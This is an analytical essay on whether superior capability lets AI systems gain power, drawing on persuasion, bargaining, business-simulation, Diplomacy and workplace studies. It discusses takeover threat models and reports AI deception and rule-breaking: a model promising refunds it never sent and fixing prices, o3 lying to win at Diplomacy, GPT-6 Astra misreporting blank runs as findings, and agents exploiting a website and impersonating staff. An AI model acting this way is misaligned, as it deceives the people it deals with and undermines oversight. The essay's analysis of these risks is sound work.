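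A lack of trust also puts AI systems at a disadvantage. Grace points out that a system with slightly wrong aims does slightly worse work, and that even a system with the right aims is less attractive to employers if they cannot check its aims. She expects people with simpler tools to get the jobs in which trust matters if they can do them nearly as well.

People may hand over authority to AI systems anyway, because doing so is profitable. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, and to let them take part in company decisions and perhaps operate robots and military drones. Suppose an AI manager costs $50,000 a year less than a human one, and a serious betrayal by it would cost the company $10 million. Hiring the AI manager makes sense for the company if the chance of betrayal is below 0.5 percent a year. If a betrayal would also cost everyone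 else $1 billion, hiring it makes sense for society only if the chance is about a hundred times lower. A company that ignores the cost to others will therefore trust AI systems too readily, and its competitors will feel pressure to do the same.

Legal barriers are also easier to get around than they look. Companies can own property and sign contracts, so an AI system that ran a company in practice would have much of what the law denies it. It would still need directors to sign the documents it gave them, but people already sign many documents without reading them. Grace herself mentions that persuasive AI systems might also get around these barriers by convincing people that AI systems are an oppressed minority and deserve more power.

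AI systems are handicapped by their lack of rights, but people can remove that handicap one decision at a time, and many would profit from doing so. Neanderthals never had such a choice about modern humans.

### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman think an AI system with long-term aims of its own would have to beat future people who use AI for engineering, research and advice, not people without AI, as is usually assumed. They picture two companies with equally good AI engineers, one run by a human chief executive and the other by an AI. Since they expect intelligence to add little to long-range strategy, they doubt that the company run by an AI would have much of an advantage.

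This view has considerable merit. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people can often use work they couldn't have done themselves. Barak and Edelman also suggest that AI tools could help programmers write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, which would protect against both human criminals and hostile AI. If a system with dangerous aims had a valuable skill, researchers might be able to extract the skill without the aims.

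Grace adds that AI art programs made people much faster at producing art, so an independent AI artist might be barely faster than a person who uses one. She sees three possible advantages for an independent system. People may have no equivalent tool, the system can consider the final goal at every step, and it can use its skills without passing questions back and forth. This last advantage matters mostly for small, quick tasks. Someone who can multiply in her head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator, but a decision about a mortgage is important enough to justify finding one.

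Partnerships between people and AI may stop being useful as AI improves, as seems to have happened in chess. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero and the jump in playing strength that followed, presumably because the human would add nothing. A reader of Grace argues more generally that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person working with one. That follows only if AI is better at the part the person still does. Chess is a single task with a clear winner, but a person in a company may contribute a licence, a reputation or the trust of customers.

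Human partners can slow an AI system down even when their contribution is useful. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours and AI can do any part of it 50 times as fast. A fully automated team finishes in 2 hours. If people keep 10 hours of decisions for themselves and AI tools cut the other 90 hours to 1.8, the project takes 11.8 hours, almost six times as long. If people can cut their own part to one hour, the project takes about 3 hours. If both teams must also wait 100 hours for a laboratory test, the fully automated team takes 102 hours and the team with 10 hours of human decisions takes 111.8, only about 10% longer. People with AI tools will therefore keep up best with fully automated teams where physical processes take a long time, as in medicine or construction, and worst where everything happens on computers, as in hacking or financial trading.

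Human involvement slows AI agents down, but the agents still often need it. In 2026, the venture capitalist Tunguz reported OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents do about three workdays' worth of work for each engineer's day. Yet more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human help. For now, removing the person would speed up the work but spoil much of it. As agents need less help, each check will catch fewer mistakes but take just as much time, so companies will be tempted to stop checking.

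Barak and Edelman's view also depends on the tools continuing to serve the people who use them. Karnofsky worries that the AI systems people rely on for defence might coordinate with the attacking systems. Tools that do only short, narrow tasks are less likely to do this than agents with their own aims, which is why Barak and Edelman want developers to concentrate on building such tools. Using defensive models from a different developer, with different training, would also help, because a second copy of the attacking model would probably share its aims.

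## How far greater capability gives current AI systems more influence

Researchers can now directly test how much influence AI systems gain from greater capability, rather than inferring it from clever people or Neanderthals. They measure how far a political discussion moves someone's opinion, or what price a system gets in a sale. More capable systems usually do better, but the gain from general capability is mostly modest. Specific training, speed or the role a system plays often matters more.

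### Persuasion and model size

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 UK adults discuss politics with 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Training the largest model took roughly 64,000 times as much computing power as training the smallest.

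Across all the models, opinion moved about 1.6 points further for each tenfold increase in computing power. A model trained with $k$ times as much computing power as another would therefore move opinion further by about

$$1.59 \times \log_{10} k \text{ points}$$

Doubling the computing power adds only half a point, while the whole 64,000-fold range adds about 7.6.

Size seems to matter less among the most advanced models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size among these models, whose developers had each used different post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training. According to the formula, a model would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points.

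Targeted training helped small models too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A small open model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that took about 50 times as much computing power to train.

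The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, true or false. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. So a model can become more persuasive without becoming more capable in general, much as a person can by taking a sales course.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In one test, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. A chat raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. The comparison is a little unfair to human persuaders, since a video of a minute or less can't answer objections.

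General capability was a poor guide to which of these four models would persuade best. xAI's Grok 4 had recently scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, yet it raised support by only 18.8 points, the least of the four. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 raised it the most, by 22.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, because an older model had done no better than advertisements. That may be right over several years of progress.

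### AI against skilled persuaders

Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment comparing how well AI and people persuade, with 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than people 64.4 percent of the time when it had personal information about the person it was trying to persuade. On the Elo scale, that would be a lead of about 100 points, which is small by the standards of chess programs. The same review calls personalization decisive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in far larger experiments that it added less than half a percentage point on average.

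In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) reported a stricter test with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They and several leading AI models then held text conversations with members of the public. The table shows how far opinions moved on average, on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

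| Human persuaders | Movement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Crowd workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters beat the random crowd workers by 3.6 points, and the AI models beat the debaters by 4.6. On this task, AI is further above some of the world's best debaters than they are above ordinary people. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people, and the best of them was 4 points behind AI.

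The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then used about 50 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also limited the AI to human speed and length. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI had written 294 almost instantly. Under the human limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It had been winning by supplying more material rather than by making better arguments word for word. That is less impressive intellectually, but it still changes people's minds, and no debater can write that much relevant material that quickly.

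Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate money to Save the Children.

How much power this brings depends on how many people take part in such conversations and how long the effect lasts. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the change in opinion remained after a month. Suppose one campaign uses AI, its rival uses elite debaters, and each talks to one voter in five. A month later the AI's lead would have moved average opinion by

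$$4.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

That could decide a close election but would not change the result of most others. In practice the rival could never find enough elite debaters, so the AI's low cost would probably matter more than its skill. The rival could also use AI, which would eliminate the lead. Participants in these studies were also paid to take part, and few voters may choose to spend fifteen minutes debating housing policy with an AI.

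### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each got $100 to spend and told a Claude model what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents then haggled with one another without the employees' help. The company ran the market four times. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

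Employees with Opus, the stronger model, made about two more deals than those with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in fewer than six. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

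These figures imply that the price depends on the agents' relative skill. Let $p$ be the price of an item when both agents are Haiku. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer gets $p + 2.68$, and a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer gets $p - 2.45$. If both agents are Opus, the price is $p + 2.68 - 2.45$, which is 23 cents above $p$. Upgrading both agents therefore barely changes the price, while moving the better agent from one side to the other changes it by about 25%.

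The employees with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A person with a weaker agent may therefore lose a little on every transaction without realizing it. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

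Other experiments have had more mixed results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models acted as buyers and sellers in a supply chain and bargained under 16 combinations of conditions, 15 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles, largely because it held out longer. But among models from different companies, the more capable one did not reliably get the larger share.

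In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the two models that did best as buyers captured between 42 and 50 percent of the available gain, no more than an equal split would have given them. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) found that the older GPT-3.5 was a very poor seller but an extremely successful buyer, so the role mattered more than the model's general capability.

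Some models also failed to use the bargaining power they had. A seller with another offer can refuse a low bid that a seller who must sell today would have to accept. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models in a strong position conceded more than models in a weak one, and sellers in a weak position opened with the same extreme demands as sellers in a strong one. These were mostly small or older models, and the fault looks easy to fix in training, since a developer can reward profit.

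### Running a shop

Running a shop tests whether skill in single deals adds up over time. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let employees talk it into discounts and lost money.

Later models have done better at running a simulated business. Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to stock. In the first version, in early 2025, the best model ended with about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. The one person who tried it ended with $844. In a second version, which simulates a whole year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, compared with about $5,500 for the best model three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could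 make about $63,000.

Some of the extra money came from conduct that might later harm a real business. Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised refunds it didn't send and agreed prices with competitors. The simulation lasts one year, nobody in it sues, and few customers remember how they were treated.

### Games that need allies

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a struggle for power. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and none can conquer much without help from others. Players make promises in private but can break them, and everyone's moves take effect at the same time.

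In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. One part of the program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. Cicero finished in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its opponents.

Cicero got about 1.8 times an equal share, which among seven players would be 14.3 percent. A Go program with a comparable lead in skill might win nearly every game. A lead helps less in Diplomacy because the other players can unite against whoever is ahead. Cicero's success also seems to have come more from its moves than from its messages. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and her colleagues studied two dozen more games in 2024 and found that the program consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and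 persuading them.

More recent language models can deceive. In 2025 the media company Every had several models play Diplomacy against one another, and OpenAI's o3 did best, partly by lying. It won over Claude Opus 4, a more honest player, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and Opus lost. The models played too few games to be ranked properly.

Progress has been much faster in a game without allies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the single-player strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. A single player can treat every obstacle as a puzzle, but a player who needs allies must find others willing to cooperate, and they may become less willing as that player gets stronger.

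### Theorems without authority

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI has also settled other famous problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions long-open mathematical problems that the model has helped solve. The model also nearly cleared the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would gain some power from it. She could expect a million-dollar prize and her choice of professorships, and governments would probably ask for her advice. Current AI systems hold no office and own nothing, and the credit and customers their abilities attract go to the companies that run them.

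The evidence can't show that superhuman ability brings no power, because the present position of AI systems reflects what people allow. No AI system has any legal power, so differences in ability can't show up as differences in legal power. Similarly, no test score could have predicted which British women sat in Parliament in 1850, because the law kept all of them out.

Project Deal includes a small example of what it means for an AI to own something today. One employee told her agent to buy itself something for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on the agent's behalf.

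AI's successes attract resources. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. People chose to spend that money and could choose to stop, but stopping is costly for a company that has built its business on a model. That cost gives the model's continued use a kind of protection, even though no law requires it.

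### Work that is hard to grade

AI systems could gain authority because people hand over decisions to them, and how much people hand over depends on how well the systems do ordinary jobs. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them against the standard it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

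The failures often came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models, when a competent employee would first have suspected the set-up.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability. So a model can have the best benchmark results available and still not be good enough to take over the work.

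AI agents similarly fall short on paid freelance work, but they are improving rapidly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8 percent.

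AI may gain authority more suddenly than these scores suggest. When a model does a task to 65 or even 90 percent of the standard, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and so keeps control of the result. Once the work is reliably good enough, the person can stop checking. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A model's average score can therefore rise for a long time while the model takes over very little work, and then a small further gain can let it take over a whole job.

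In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as proofs that a computer can check line by line, and open-ended tasks such as research, where experts have to argue about whether a paper is worth reading. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think society will change more slowly, because people and organisations take time to adapt. For example, a drug that AI discovers in a week still needs years of clinical trials.

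If AI is much worse at open-ended work than at well-defined tasks, that matters a great deal for power, since winning over a cabinet and holding a company together are among the most open-ended kinds of work. It would also explain how AI can be far ahead of people in mathematics yet struggle to run a shop. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) objects to the habit of treating AI as akin to a separate species.

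However, the boundary between the two kinds of task is less fixed than this suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues made persuasion, which sounds open-ended, something a computer could score, by asking people for their opinions before and after the attempt to persuade them. Profit from a negotiation is even easier to score. Developers can train models on the many parts of the pursuit of power that give a quick, measurable result. Loyalty over ten years and a reputation for good judgement are harder to score.

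Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat the obstacles as permanent. They want institutions to reform, for instance by testing drugs faster, so that people benefit from AI sooner. Some of those obstacles also limit how much AI systems can do without people, so removing them could increase the systems' influence, even when the reasons for removing them are good.

### Aims, stakes and rules

Nearly all the systems in these experiments were pursuing goals that people gave them. A chatbot that talks someone out of supporting a higher minimum wage increases the influence of whoever wrote its instructions. A system with its own aims would have to conceal them, which should make it less effective, because people discount advice once they suspect the adviser has a hidden interest. But it could wait for the conversations that mattered most to its aims, without an experimenter choosing the topic.

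The stakes were also low. An employee who loses $2.45 on a lamp has little reason to inspect her agent's work, and someone who changes their mind about college fees in a survey loses nothing. People take more care when they buy a house or adopt a constitution, and they consult others first. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most studies of AI persuasion have concerned public policy and used participants from the United States and Britain. Those studies offer little guidance on whether a general would follow an AI system's orders.

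The rules capped what ability could win. Suppose a seller would rather keep her bicycle than take less than $40, and the buyer would pay at most $80. If each side can walk away, the price has to fall between those two figures, so the best bargainer imaginable can do only $40 better than the worst. For any item, the most that skill can gain is

$$b - s$$

where $b$ is the highest price the buyer would accept and $s$ the lowest the seller would. Deceiving the other side about what the item is worth can stretch this limit, and theft ignores it. The small gains in Project Deal are therefore good evidence about markets, where each side can refuse, and weak evidence about conflicts in which the stronger side does not need the other's consent.

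AI agents sometimes break rules that people expect them to follow. In October 2026, during another organisation's safety evaluation, agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI, the agents did not access any private data.
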